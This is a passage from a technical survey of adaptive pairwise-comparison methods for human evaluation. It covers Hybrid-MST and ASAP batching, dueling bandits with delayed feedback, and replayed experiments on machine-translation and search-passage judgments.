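A pair is informative if its answer is likely to change the estimated scores. The usual measure is the **expected information gain**. *Hybrid-MST* (Li, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2018) calculates it as the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that would remain if the two scores were known exactly. If the difference between two scores is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the first system wins with probability 0.27 or 0.73 under the Bradley-Terry model, and the gain is about 0.11. If the difference is equally likely to be +3 or +5, the first system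 wins with probability 0.95 or 0.99. The answer is then nearly certain in advance, so the gain is only 0.009.

### The spanning tree

An obvious way to form a batch is to take the pairs with the highest gains, but these often involve the same few systems. In this invented example, the gains for four systems are:

| Pair | Information gain | Weight (1/gain) |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.10 | 10 |
| A–C | 0.09 | 11 |
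| B–C | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| C–D | 0.04 | 25 |
| B–D | 0.02 | 50 |
| A–D | 0.01 | 100 |

The three best pairs are A–B, A–C and B–C, which leave out D altogether.

Hybrid-MST treats the systems as points and the pairs as lines between them, and gives each line a weight of one divided by the pair's gain. It finds the **minimum spanning tree**, the set of lines that connects all the points with the lowest total weight, by starting from any point and repeatedly adding the line with the lowest weight that reaches a new one. Starting from A, it adds A–B, then A–C. B–C has the next lowest weight but reaches no new point, so the algorithm adds C–D instead. The batch is A–B, A–C and C–D.

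A tree on n systems has n − 1 pairs, and every system appears in at least one of them. Different judges can make the n − 1 comparisons at the same time.

Hybrid-MST starts by choosing the single best pair each time, then switches to tree-based batches once the number of comparisons reaches the number of pairs, n(n−1)/2. In simulations with 10 to 40 systems, Li and colleagues found that choosing one pair at a time was generally more accurate up to that point. After it, trees were better, especially when judges made many errors.

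### Savings in judgments and time

The standard recommendation for a full test is that at least 15 people compare every pair, which takes 26,550 comparisons for 60 systems. In a simulation by Li and colleagues in which judges reversed 10% of their answers, Hybrid-MST reached the same accuracy with 75% to 77% fewer comparisons, or about 6,100 to 6,700. Crowd-BT needed 78% fewer comparisons to match the full test's accuracy in ordering the systems, but it needed more than the full test to match the accuracy of the scores.

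Batching reduces elapsed time much more than the number of judgments. Li and colleagues assume that a judge takes 15 seconds to watch two video clips and vote. For 100 systems, Crowd-BT also takes about three seconds to choose each pair, so 99 comparisons take 1,782 seconds, or about half an hour. One tree provides all 99 pairs at once. If 99 judges start together, they finish in 17.9 seconds, including computing time. If they work one after another, the batch takes 1,488 seconds. A real crowd would take somewhere between these two times, and comparisons from the next tree can't start until the slowest judge has answered.

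Many studies collect too few comparisons to gain much from this advantage. With 100 systems, which form 4,950 pairs, Hybrid-MST chooses its first 4,950 comparisons one at a time. Li and colleagues say that a large crowdsourced test easily reaches this number. But *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) reports that large real datasets barely reach one comparison per pair, in which case Hybrid-MST would hardly use its batches.

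### ASAP

Mikhailiuk and colleagues use spanning trees from the first comparison onward in their method, ASAP. To save computing time, most earlier methods calculate information gain from how an answer would change the scores of only the two systems in the pair. ASAP recalculates all the scores for each possible answer, with a fast approximation that makes this practical. It also skips most pairs whose outcome is already obvious, which cuts the computation by up to 80%.

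In a simulation with 200 systems, ASAP reached a set level of accuracy after 7,065 comparisons, a third fewer than the 10,550 Hybrid-MST needed. At five seconds per comparison, this is 9.8 hours of judging instead of 14.6. ASAP's comparisons fill about 36 batches of 199. Hybrid-MST would still have been choosing one pair at a time, because it switches to batches only after making as many comparisons as there are pairs, which is 19,900 for 200 systems. With 20 systems, the same accuracy took 40 minutes of judging with ASAP and 120 with Hybrid-MST.

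The simulated judges followed the model that ASAP assumes, so the results may overstate its accuracy. Mikhailiuk and colleagues therefore also drew answers from two sets of real judgments, one of images and one of videos, and ASAP was again the most accurate method.

More surprisingly, ASAP was more accurate when it chose pairs in batches than one at a time. Without the tree, it compared some systems far more often than others, and this imbalance hurt accuracy more as the comparisons accumulated. Choosing the most informative pair each time may not work best in the long run, and the tree corrects for this by including every system in each batch. These runs began at one comparison per pair, so they don't test the early stage in which Li and colleagues found it better to choose one pair at a time.

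If the scores are well spread out, ASAP mostly compares neighbouring systems along the whole scale, including the poor ones. It is therefore better suited to measuring every system than to finding the best one.

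## Dueling bandits with delayed answers

With batches, no new comparisons go out until the slowest judge has finished. Alternatively, the algorithm can choose another pair whenever a judge is free, using the answers that have come back by then. *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Yi, Kang and Li, 2024) and *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) both adapt dueling bandits to late answers, with the goal of low regret.

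### The same pair again and again

A deterministic rule makes the same choice from the same history, so if no answer arrives between two requests, it sends out the same pair twice. RUCB does nearly the same, as the four-system example showed, because the allowance for luck in its index shrinks only when answers arrive. If a pair has 100 requests outstanding, RUCB treats it as if none of those requests had been sent.

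### A delay adds to the regret

For ordinary bandits, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that this repetition has a limited cost:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δ_i G_i

Here Δ_i is the gap between the best arm's average payoff and arm i's, and G_i is the expected maximum number of unanswered requests for arm i at any one time. RUCB's proof used a single count for requests and answers. With delays, the two counts differ by at most the number of unanswered requests, and each extra request for arm i adds Δ_i to the regret.

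One way to obtain such a bound is to keep an ordinary index and calculate it from the answers that have arrived. Another is a wrapper called QPM-D, which works with any algorithm designed for immediate answers:

1. The inner algorithm chooses an arm.
2. If QPM-D has an unused answer for that arm in storage, it passes the answer on, and the inner algorithm chooses again.
3. If not, QPM-D requests that arm at every step until an answer for it arrives. It stores any surplus answers for later.

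QPM-D can use any answer for the requested arm, because all answers for that arm come from the same distribution. It repeats requests so that the inner algorithm never has to handle a delay. The result also covers problems in which the algorithm doesn't observe the payoff itself, so a pair of systems can be treated as an arm.

Individual delays may be very long, but if they are random with a mean of 100 steps, the expected maximum number of outstanding requests over a million steps is at most about 200.

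Delay adds to the regret, rather than multiplying it, only if the average payoffs stay fixed. For payoffs that may change arbitrarily, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an algorithm, each waiting for its own answer, which multiplies the regret bound. If the original bound grows as the square root of the number of steps, a constant delay of 99 steps makes it ten times larger. They believe that the two settings really do differ in this way, but they had no matching lower bounds for bandits.

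### Three hundred judges at once

Suppose two arms differ by 0.1 and at most 300 requests are outstanding at a time. The delay then adds at most 30 to the regret, however long the run. Over a million steps, the bound for a standard index algorithm without delay is about 1,100, so the delay adds less than 3%. Over 1,500 steps, choosing the wrong arm every time gives a regret of 150, and the 30 from the delay is a fifth of that.

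For someone who pays per comparison, the loss is easier to see as wasted judgments. Suppose ten systems have been through a small pilot, 1,500 comparisons remain, and 300 judges start together and work at the same pace. A deterministic rule gives all 300 the same pair. If that pair's gap is 0.20, 38 answers would be enough to show which system is better with 95% confidence, so the other 262, or 17% of the budget, are wasted. The budget covers only five batches of 300, so the rule can choose at most five of the 45 pairs. For a search engine with a million queries ahead of it, the same waste would be only 0.03% of the queries.

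### Missing answers that look like votes

Yi and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the algorithm can't distinguish a missing answer from a vote. In their example, an online shop suggests product B to a customer who is looking at product A. Until the customer clicks on B, staying with A looks like a preference for A. Such delays can be long. In data from the advertising company Criteo, 35% of responses arrived within an hour, while 13% appeared two weeks later.

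In the model, each comparison has a first and a second system. The algorithm receives a 1 once a win for the first system has arrived. It receives a 0 before then, or if the second system wins, so only wins for the first system are delayed. If people prefer the first system 60% of the time and half of the answers have arrived, the algorithm receives a 1 in only 30% of comparisons, and the better system appears to lose 70% of them.

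Yi and colleagues' main algorithm, RUCB-Delay, corrects for this using the full distribution of delays, which the operator has to know. Let τ_d be the probability that an answer arrives within d steps. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each pair i and j, it adds up τ_d over all their comparisons, where d is the age of each comparison. The total, Ñ, is the expected number of answers so far.
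2. It adds up the evidence for i. A comparison with i in first place contributes the observed 0 or 1, and one with i in second place contributes τ_d minus the observed value.
3. It divides this sum by Ñ to estimate p_ij. With 100 comparisons, i always first and half the answers in, the estimate is 30/50, or 0.60, as it should be.
4. It adds an allowance of √(αN ln t)/Ñ, where N is the number of requests. With half the answers in, this is twice as wide as it would be without delay.
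5. It chooses a champion and an opponent from these indices, as RUCB does.

To limit storage, the algorithm ignores wins that arrive more than M steps after the request.

The regret bound resembles RUCB's, but its main terms are multiplied by 1/τ_1², where τ_1 is the probability that an answer arrives within one step. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, τ_1 is 0.01, so the factor is 10,000. This factor is very conservative because the proof treats every comparison as if it were only one step old, although nearly all answers to older comparisons have arrived. Their lower bound depends on τ_M, the share of answers that arrive within the window, and grows only as 1/√τ_M. They leave open whether the lower bound is tight.

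A second algorithm, MRR-DB-Delay, needs to know only the mean delay. Like PCOMP, it compares every surviving pair in rounds and drops any system whose observed win rate against a survivor is below ½ − γ. The margin γ starts at ½ and halves each round. With one request per step, the expected number of outstanding answers never exceeds the mean delay. A hundred missing answers distort a win rate badly after 200 comparisons but hardly at all after 10,000, so the algorithm makes its rounds long enough to keep the distortion small. The delay again only adds terms to the regret bound, the largest of which is proportional to K² times the mean delay.

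These rounds are very long for paid work. With T = 200,000 and a mean delay of 100, the formula requires about 890 comparisons per pair in round 1, compared with about 140 without delay. Round 1 can't eliminate any system, because elimination would require a win rate below zero. By the end of round 2, each pair has had about 1,970 comparisons, so ten systems need almost 89,000 comparisons before any can be eliminated.

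Yi and colleagues ran simulations on six preference matrices with 5 to 16 systems, including the arXiv rankers, the sushi data and tennis results. They repeated each simulation 100 times, with 200,000 steps per run and random delays averaging 100 steps. RUCB-Delay had the lowest regret on every matrix except tennis, while ordinary RUCB failed to converge on any of them. But the counts given to ordinary RUCB included each pending answer as a win for the second system. A crowdsourcing platform records which tasks are unfinished, so an evaluator can leave them out of the counts. The experiment doesn't show how RUCB would perform with those tasks left out.

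### Answers that never arrive

Wang and colleagues allow for lost answers. An answer counts only if it arrives within M rounds, which happens with a known probability ρ. Each candidate has a score that depends on its numerical features, and the difference between two candidates' scores determines the probability that one is preferred to the other, as in a Bradley-Terry model. In the linear version, LDB-DF, the score is a weighted sum of the features, so one answer can inform the estimates for every candidate. In the neural version, NDB-DF, a neural network calculates the score.

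Each round of LDB-DF has four steps:

1. Fit the weights to all the comparisons sent out so far. Each win for the first candidate that has arrived counts 1/ρ times, to make up for the wins that were lost.
2. Choose the candidate with the highest estimated score as the first of the pair.
3. Choose as the second the candidate with the highest sum of estimated score and an exploration bonus. The bonus is large if earlier requests reveal little about how the two candidates differ.
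4. Send out the pair and immediately update the record of requests behind the bonus.

Because of the last step, the bonus for a pair shrinks as soon as a judge receives the pair. Although the rule is deterministic, it can move on to other opponents while answers are outstanding. This idea also appears in a live test of synthetic speech. The first candidate can change too, because step 1 counts each outstanding request as a vote against the candidate in first place until the answer arrives.

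Suppose ρ is 0.8 and 60 out of 100 judges prefer the first candidate. About 48 of those 60 votes arrive, and step 1 multiplies them by 1.25 to get back to 60. The fitting formula counts the remainder as votes for the second candidate, whether they are real votes or missing answers. An evaluator who knows which answers are missing could leave them out instead. About 80 answers arrive, and 48 of them favour the first candidate, which is also 60%. For a single pair, this is more precise, because the weighted estimate's variance is 30% higher here. Leaving out missing answers is safe as long as the chance of losing an answer doesn't depend on who won, which Wang and colleagues also assume.

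The regret bound for LDB-DF grows as (M/ρ) · d√T, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. If M is 100 and ρ is 0.8, the delay multiplies the bound by 125. This happens because the weight 1/ρ is correct only for comparisons at least M rounds old, as answers to newer ones have had less time to arrive. At most about M comparisons are affected at a time, but the proof widens the margin of error in every round to cover them.

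Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms on synthetic problems with 20 candidates and 20 features, and on 29 tasks in which the candidates were 500 prompts for a language model. They scored each prompt by its accuracy on 50 test items, so no human judges were involved. The weighted methods had lower regret than versions that either left out missing answers or filled them in with the model's own predictions. The single-pair calculation doesn't predict the advantage over leaving out missing answers, so that advantage may not carry over to a plain table of wins.

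### Random choices spread the requests

Thompson sampling makes fresh random draws for each request, so its choices vary even when no answers arrive. In the earlier four-system example, suppose A is the first system in each pair, no new answers arrive, and the evaluator has ruled out identical pairs. At step 202, RUCB would ask every judge to compare A with D. Double Thompson Sampling would ask nearly two thirds of them to compare A with B, about a quarter to compare A with D, and the rest to compare A with C. Opponents that seem more likely to beat A get more requests.

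Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, measured the effect for ordinary bandits. They simulated a news site choosing among ten articles, with old articles occasionally giving way to new ones, and delivered the feedback only at fixed intervals. They compared Thompson sampling with UCB, the deterministic index rule that RUCB adapts. The regret after a million steps, averaged over 100 runs, was:

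| Steps between deliveries | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 |

When feedback arrived every 100 steps, regret was 54% higher for UCB and 27% higher for Thompson sampling than with immediate feedback. When it arrived every 1,000 steps, regret was 9.4 times as high for UCB and 6.5 times as high for Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling's random choices therefore reduce the effect of delay but don't eliminate it, because the algorithm doesn't account for outstanding requests.

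For dueling bandits, Wu and Liu found that longer delays raised regret much faster for ECW-RMED, a relative of RMED that looks for Copeland winners, than for Double Thompson Sampling. Mohankumar and Khapra also simulated late answers, using translation data. Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, proved regret guarantees for ordinary Thompson sampling without modifying it for delays. In their simulations, it matched or outperformed algorithms built for late feedback. Blanchet, Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Delay-Adaptive Learning in Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, give regret bounds under unknown random delays for modified versions of both Thompson sampling and index rules.

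### Delays that depend on the judges

Both dueling-bandit papers draw each delay at random from a fixed distribution and measure it in steps, with one request per step. On a crowdsourcing platform, the delay in steps depends on how many people are working. If a comparison takes 15 seconds and one judge is working, each answer arrives before the next request. If 300 judges work at the same speed, about 300 other requests go out before each answer arrives. The evaluator can shorten the delay by admitting fewer judges, but the study then takes longer.

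Delays also differ between judges. One person may take a break with several tasks open, so those answers all arrive late or not at all. Neither model includes this correlation between delays. Yi and colleagues note that their analysis could allow delays to depend on the pair being compared, since people may hesitate longer over two similar options.

A more serious problem arises if response time depends on the answer. Suppose half of the judges prefer A and answer in 10 seconds, while the others prefer B and take 30. After 20 seconds, every answer received favours A, although the systems are equally good. Neither leaving out the missing answers nor dividing by an average arrival rate corrects this. The random choices in Thompson sampling don't help either, because they are based on the same one-sided answers.

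Both papers bound the regret over T steps, but neither sets a total budget or bounds the chance of choosing the wrong system when it runs out. If an evaluator can pay for 1,500 comparisons and keeps 300 judges busy, about 300 answers are still outstanding when the last request goes out. Those answers, a fifth of the total, can help decide the winner but arrive too late to influence which pairs the judges see.

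## Text generation: thirteen algorithms replayed on human judgments

Machine translation researchers tried adaptive comparisons before they turned to dueling bandits. WMT, an annual contest between translation systems, ranked its entrants by human preferences and chose at random which systems each judge saw. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, adapted TrueSkill, a method Microsoft developed to rate and match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill stores an estimate of each system's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. After each comparison, it raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, by more when the result is surprising. To form a pair, it takes one system, such as the one with the most uncertain skill, and picks an opponent with probability proportional to e^(−d), where d is the difference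 between the two estimates. It is about 2.5 times as likely to pick an opponent 0.1 away as one 1.0 away. On stored French–English judgments from the 2013 contest, the method sorted 13 systems into distinct groups with 25,000 comparisons, while the contest had used 80,000. WMT adopted TrueSkill in 2014 to calculate its official rankings but still chose the systems for each judge at random. Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2014), in *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, call using TrueSkill to choose them an "unexplored avenue".

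### Replaying stored answers

Mohankumar and Khapra tested how many human judgments 13 dueling-bandit algorithms need to find the best system, without ranking all the others as TrueSkill does. They used 13 existing datasets of human judgments on computer-generated text. Seven come from the WMT contests of 2015 and 2016, three cover grammar correction, and the other three cover paraphrasing, summarisation and turning structured data into sentences. When an algorithm selects two systems to compare, it receives an existing human judgment of their outputs on a randomly chosen input. A tie counts as half a win for each system, and in two of the datasets about half of the judgments are ties.

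They ran each algorithm 200 times on each dataset and recorded which system it would pick as the winner after each judgment. They measured efficiency by **annotation complexity**, the smallest number of judgments from which point on at least 190 of the 200 runs pick the true winner (the dataset's Condorcet winner). The baseline is uniform sampling, which chooses each pair with the same probability.

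The following table gives the annotation complexity of uniform sampling and four of the algorithms.

| Dataset | Systems | Stored judgments | Uniform | Interleaved Filter | Double Thompson Sampling | RUCB | RMED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–English 2015 | 14 | 31,577 | 2,837 | 101,380 | 4,850 | 1,655 | 1,707 |
| Russian–English 2015 | 13 | 44,539 | 12,265 | 162,536 | 13,317 | 4,536 | 1,929 |
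| German–English 2015 | 13 | 40,535 | 17,795 | 261,300 | 16,473 | 6,222 | 4,047 |
| Turkish–English 2016 | 9 | 10,188 | 19,479 | 117,762 | 10,089 | 3,125 | 2,028 |
| Romanian–English 2016 | 7 | 15,822 | 24,647 | 282,142 | 9,214 | 5,697 | 5,113 |
| Czech–English 2016 | 12 | 125,788 | 10,262 | 135,718 | 8,618 | 3,329 | 1,612 |
| German–English 2016 | 10 | 20,937 | 3,032 | 75,014 | 4,654 | 1,636 | 864 |
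| Grammar, student essays | 7 | 20,328 | 8,115 | 226,625 | 4,355 | 2,732 | 2,093 |
| Grammar, Wikipedia | 7 | 20,832 | 34,443 | 364,304 | 11,530 | 5,617 | 5,647 |
| Grammar, CoNLL-2014 | 13 | 16,209 | 61,369 | 713,522 | 18,199 | 19,024 | 9,364 |
| Data to text, E2E | 16 | 17,089 | 65,739 | 718,492 | 19,940 | 10,924 | 3,753 |
| Paraphrases, ParaBank | 28 | 151,148 | 825,211 | 605,825 | 170,467 | 41,149 | 24,132 |
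| Summaries, TL;DR | 11 | 4,809 | 5,893 | 70,071 | 1,354 | 1,647 | 1,162 |

RMED1, the basic version of RMED, needed 80% fewer judgments than uniform sampling on average. The reduction ranged from 40% on the Finnish data to 97% on ParaBank. At 36 cents per judgment, the price in the web search study, finding the best of the 28 ParaBank systems would cost about $8,700 with RMED1 and $297,000 with uniform sampling. Mohankumar and Khapra repeated the test on subsets of those 28 systems. The number of judgments needed grew with the square of the number of systems under uniform sampling, but roughly in proportion to it under RMED1.

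RMED needed the fewest judgments of the 13 algorithms on only six datasets, but on every dataset it needed at most 2.4 times the minimum. Other algorithms were less consistent. Beat the Mean needed the fewest judgments on E2E (2,541) and ParaBank (10,175), but on three other datasets it had not reached the target after a million.

Double Thompson Sampling needed between 1.2 and 7 times as many judgments as RMED, and on three translation datasets it did worse than uniform sampling. Wu and Liu had found that it had lower regret than RMED1 on search data, so the order of the algorithms by regret doesn't carry over to the number of judgments needed. Mohankumar and Khapra attribute part of the difference to RMED and RUCB's assumption that a Condorcet winner exists, which lets them drop weak systems quickly. Double Thompson Sampling doesn't make this assumption.

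### Why Interleaved Filter did so badly

Interleaved Filter did worse than uniform sampling on every dataset except ParaBank, and on the Finnish data it needed 36 times as many judgments. Its proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. In a 2021 thesis on the same study, Mohankumar checked these conditions in each dataset:

| Condition | Datasets that satisfy it |
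|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | 13 of 13 |
| Total order | 5 of 13 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 1 of 13 (Romanian–English) |
| Stochastic triangle inequality | 0 of 13 |

Violations of these conditions can't be the whole explanation, because Interleaved Filter needed 11 times as many judgments as uniform sampling on the Romanian data, where strong stochastic transitivity holds.

A larger factor is probably that Interleaved Filter keeps its random first champion until a rival's lead is almost certain. With seven systems and T = 100,000, a rival that beats the champion by 0.05 needs about 6,200 comparisons with it to take its place. The champion also plays its other five opponents in turn, so the first change may come only after about 37,000 comparisons in total. Until then, an evaluator who asks for the best system so far gets the original random choice. Uniform sampling returns whichever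 system is ahead, which is often the right one long before its lead is certain.

### A winner known in advance

Annotation complexity, the number of judgments an algorithm needs to be right in 95% of runs, can be measured in a replay because the right answer is already known. A live evaluator doesn't know the answer and so can't use this measure to decide when to stop. After 864 judgments, RMED is right 95% of the time on the 2016 German–English data but much less often on ParaBank, and an evaluator with a new set of systems can't tell which case applies. The number of systems is a poor guide, since RMED needed 5,113 judgments for the 7 Romanian–English systems and 864 for the 10 German–English ones. An algorithm also needs many more judgments to certify its answer than to get it right, as the stopping test for a single pair showed.

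Mohankumar and Khapra also fixed the number of judgments and measured how often each algorithm identified the true winner, which is more directly useful to someone with a fixed budget. On the Turkish data, RMED was more accurate than RUCB, uniform sampling and Relative Confidence Sampling (RCS) at every number they tried, up to 4,000 judgments. Trends were similar on the other datasets. In theory, uniform sampling eventually overtakes algorithms that keep regret low, but these budgets were evidently too small for that.

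In seven of the 13 cases in the table, uniform sampling needed more judgments than the dataset contained, and on ParaBank it needed more than five times as many. The replay must therefore have used the same human answers repeatedly. RMED's totals are all smaller than the datasets, but it probably also reused answers because it concentrates on a few pairs. ParaBank has about 400 stored judgments per pair, so RMED's total of 24,132 would use up the judgments for about 60 of the 378 pairs.

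The comparison between algorithms remains valid when answers are reused, since they all run on the same preference matrix, but the identity of the "true" winner becomes less certain. Uniform sampling needed about 2,180 judgments per pair on ParaBank, which suggests that the winner leads its closest rival by only about 0.02. With 400 stored answers, that lead amounts to roughly 208 to 192, as weak a result as the close final in the Sequential Halving example. The replay treats the lead as exact, but a new set of judges might well prefer the other system.

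WMT's own results raise the same doubt. According to *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016), three systems tied for first place in Turkish–English and two in Romanian–English, while Czech–English and German–English each had a single winner. RMED needed more judgments for the two contests with ties, although they had fewer systems. WMT ranks systems by overall skill, not by results against each opponent, so a tie doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner. But it does mean that the replay used some judgments to find a winner that the organisers did not consider clearly better.

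All 13 datasets had a Condorcet winner, so the study doesn't show how RMED, RUCB or RCS would perform without one. Cycles were common further down the rankings, as the small number of total orders indicates. WMT also noted cycles among its entrants in 2015 and called a complete ranking "somewhat bogus".

### Ten comparisons from one ranking

Mohankumar and Khapra derived most of the stored pairwise answers from rankings or scores of several outputs. WMT asks for rankings because they produce comparisons faster. Its judges ranked five translations of a sentence, and the study split each ranking into ten pairs. For ParaBank, E2E and two of the grammar datasets, the study derived preferences from numerical scores that judges gave to several outputs side by side.

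Ranking five translations yields ten pairwise comparisons at once, an advantage that an adaptive algorithm gives up when it requests one pair at a time. Suppose the ranking takes four times as long as a single comparison. Judges then produce comparisons 2.5 times as fast by ranking. If RMED needs 80% fewer comparisons than uniform sampling with rankings, it would save only half of the judges' time.

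That calculation probably understates RMED's advantage, because the ten comparisons from one ranking share a judge and a sentence and so are not independent. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that TrueSkill's predictions from 400 comparisons were less accurate when it processed them as 40 five-way contests than when it processed them separately. The difference had almost disappeared by 6,400 comparisons.

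### Answers from automatic metrics

Mohankumar and Khapra further reduced the number of human judgments by using automatic metrics instead of people for some comparisons. BLEU, the oldest common metric, counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference. Bleurt is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. Mohankumar and Khapra also trained their own network, called Electra after the language model it is built on, to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer.

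BLEU and Bleurt score one output at a time, so the study first converts a pair of scores into a preference. The simplest conversion is p̂ = ½ + (f₁ − f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the two scores, scaled so that p̂ stays between 0 and 1. If p̂ is close to ½, the study predicts a tie. Two alternatives based on the Bradley-Terry model were about equally accurate.

**Random mixing** gives the algorithm a metric's answer with a fixed probability, 80% for most datasets, and a person's answer otherwise. On the Turkish data, RMED needed 2,028 human judgments alone and 237 with Bleurt, or about 1,185 answers in total with Bleurt's included. Averaged over 12 datasets, mixing in Bleurt reduced the number of human judgments by 70%, and mixing in Electra reduced it by 73%. The study left out the summarisation data here because every existing metric did worse than chance on them and there were too few suitable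 judgments to train Electra.

The algorithm now looks for the winner of a blended matrix, which may not be the system people prefer. Suppose people prefer A to B 52% of the time, but the metric favours A in only 49% of cases. If the metric supplies 80% of the answers, A's win rate is 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.496, and B appears to be better. More judgments then only strengthen the evidence for the wrong system. A metric that narrows the gap without changing the winner increases the number of judgments needed. BLEU predicted only 41.5% of the translation answers correctly, and on several translation datasets RMED needed more human judgments with BLEU than without it.

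**Uncertainty-aware selection** uses a human judgment only when the metric's prediction is uncertain. The study runs the neural network 20 times on the same pair, with a random part of the network switched off each time. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the 20 predictions, the same form as the expected information gain in Hybrid-MST. If ten runs give A a probability of 0.9 and ten give it 0.1, the score is 0.37, and a person makes the comparison. If all 20 runs give 0.5, the score is zero, and the metric's prediction of a tie stands. This method needed about 37% fewer human judgments than random mixing.

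**UCB elimination** removes weak systems before anyone judges them. For each pair of systems, it averages the metric's predicted preferences over the whole test set and adds an allowance for uncertainty. It then counts how many opponents each system might beat. With the usual threshold of 0.8, it keeps one of ten systems only if that system might beat at least eight of the other nine.

The allowance is meant to protect the true winner from the metric's errors, but it shrinks as the test set grows. If the network's predictions for a single sentence vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the allowance over 3,000 sentences is less than 0.001. It therefore covers random variation but not a consistent bias against one system. If the metric wrongly removes the best system at this stage, human judgments cannot restore it.

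Combining the last two methods saved the most on average. The table below shows the number of human judgments needed on four of the datasets.

| Method | German–English 2016 | CoNLL-2014 | E2E | ParaBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMED alone | 864 | 9,364 | 3,753 | 24,132 |
| Random mixing, Electra | 152 | 3,302 | 326 | 1,044 |
| Uncertainty-aware selection, Electra | 114 | 1,557 | 67 | 858 |
| UCB elimination, Electra | 414 | 2,943 | 1,112 | 9,870 |
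| Last two methods combined, Electra | 51 | 782 | 40 | 2,247 |
| Last two methods combined, Bleurt | 25 | 9,995 | 256 | 4,570 |

Averaged over the 12 datasets, the combination with Electra needed 89% fewer human judgments than RMED alone, and the combination with Bleurt needed 84% fewer. These savings are in addition to RMED's 80%.

The smallest totals depended heavily on the metric. E2E has 16 systems and 120 pairs, so 40 human answers don't cover every pair even once, and the metric effectively chose the winner. The replay could confirm that choice because the winner was already known, but a live evaluator with only 40 judgments could do little to check it.

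Electra's savings also depend on earlier human judgments, which annotation complexity excludes. Mohankumar and Khapra trained and tuned it on 650,000 examples for translation, 180,000 for ParaBank and 11,000 for E2E. Without a metric, RMED would have needed only 24,132 judgments for ParaBank and 3,753 for E2E. The method makes sense for an annual contest that can reuse old data, but for a single evaluation, collecting the training data would take far more judgments than the method saves. Bleurt needs no new training data, although the study still used human judgments to tune how much to rely on it.

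Before using a metric, Mohankumar and Khapra recommend judging a few examples by hand and checking how many of the answers it predicts. This test identifies metrics that are no better than chance, but it is a weak guide to how much a metric will reduce the number of human judgments needed. On the CoNLL-2014 data, Bleurt and Electra predicted 81.5% and 81.6% of answers correctly, yet the combined method reduced the number of judgments by more than 90% with Electra and slightly increased it with Bleurt. On E2E, Electra was right only 54% of the time, and always answering "tie" would have been right 50% of the time, yet the reduction was 99%. The reduction depends on whether the metric's errors cancel out across sentences or consistently favour the wrong system.

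### Delays of up to 32 comparisons

The study also simulated judges working in parallel. With a delay of d, the algorithm chooses each pair without the answers to the previous d comparisons. Mohankumar and Khapra tested five algorithms on the 2016 German–English data with delays from 0 to 32, and found that the best were robust to delay. Across the delays, the standard deviation of annotation complexity was 64 judgments for RMED and 63 for RCS. This is the most direct evidence that sequential algorithms can work when many judges work at once.

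Without delay, RMED needed 864 judgments on this dataset and RCS needed 1,537, so the standard deviations are about 7% and 4% of those counts. They don't show whether the number of judgments rose with the delay or just fluctuated. If RMED's count rose linearly with the delay, a standard deviation of 64 would mean it needed roughly 200 more judgments at a delay of 32 than with no delay, an increase of nearly a quarter.

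Even that increase could be worth accepting to save time. A delay of 32 is equivalent to 33 judges working at the same pace. If each comparison takes 15 seconds, 864 judgments made one at a time take 3.6 hours, while 33 judges would complete 1,064 in about eight minutes.

How these algorithms choose pairs probably helps. RMED's opening pass over all 45 pairs does not depend on any answers, and in its later loops consecutive requests usually involve different systems. RCS chooses its champion by random draws, much as Double Thompson Sampling does, which also spreads the requests. RUCB has neither advantage to the same degree. Mohankumar and Khapra give no standard deviation for it.

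The simulated delays were also easy to handle, because every answer arrived in order and after the same number of steps, whichever system won. An algorithm that leaves out answers still pending therefore has less data, but the data aren't biased. The test doesn't cover judges whose response time depends on which system they prefer.

RMED and RCS needed the fewest judgments on German–English, so a given delay affected a larger share of the run there than on the other datasets. Even so, a delay of 32 comparisons is less than 4% of RMED's 864. With 300 judges working at once, RMED would request more than a third of those 864 judgments before the first answer came back.

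## Web search passages: a fixed budget of paid judgments

Mohankumar and Khapra could replay stored judgments as often as they liked, but Yan and colleagues paid crowd workers for each judgment as they looked for the best answers to 50 search queries.

The candidates in the study are passages of text, not search systems. Each query is a separate dueling bandit problem with its own candidates. The query "Who is Jaffe?", for example, had 92 passages, including short biographies of the actors Nicole Jaffe and Taliesin Jaffe. A worker reads the query and two passages and picks the better answer. Search systems are scored afterwards by how high they rank the best passages. Traditionally, assessors grade every passage on a scale. But modern search systems fill their top ranks with passages that all earn high grades, which makes it hard to tell a good system from a better one.

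### Three requirements

Yan and colleagues required three things of an algorithm for choosing pairs:

1. **Near-linear growth.** The number of comparisons should grow roughly in proportion to the number of passages. Their largest set had 130 passages, which form 8,385 pairs.
2. **Tolerance of ties.** Some passages are equally good, so the algorithm must cope with gaps at or near zero. Workers always had to choose, because Yan and colleagues saw no universal way to define when two passages are nearly equal.
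3. **Few judgments per pair.** Each repeat of a pair needs a new person. A search engine gets new users all the time, but an evaluator who wants 90 votes on one pair has to recruit 90 workers for it.

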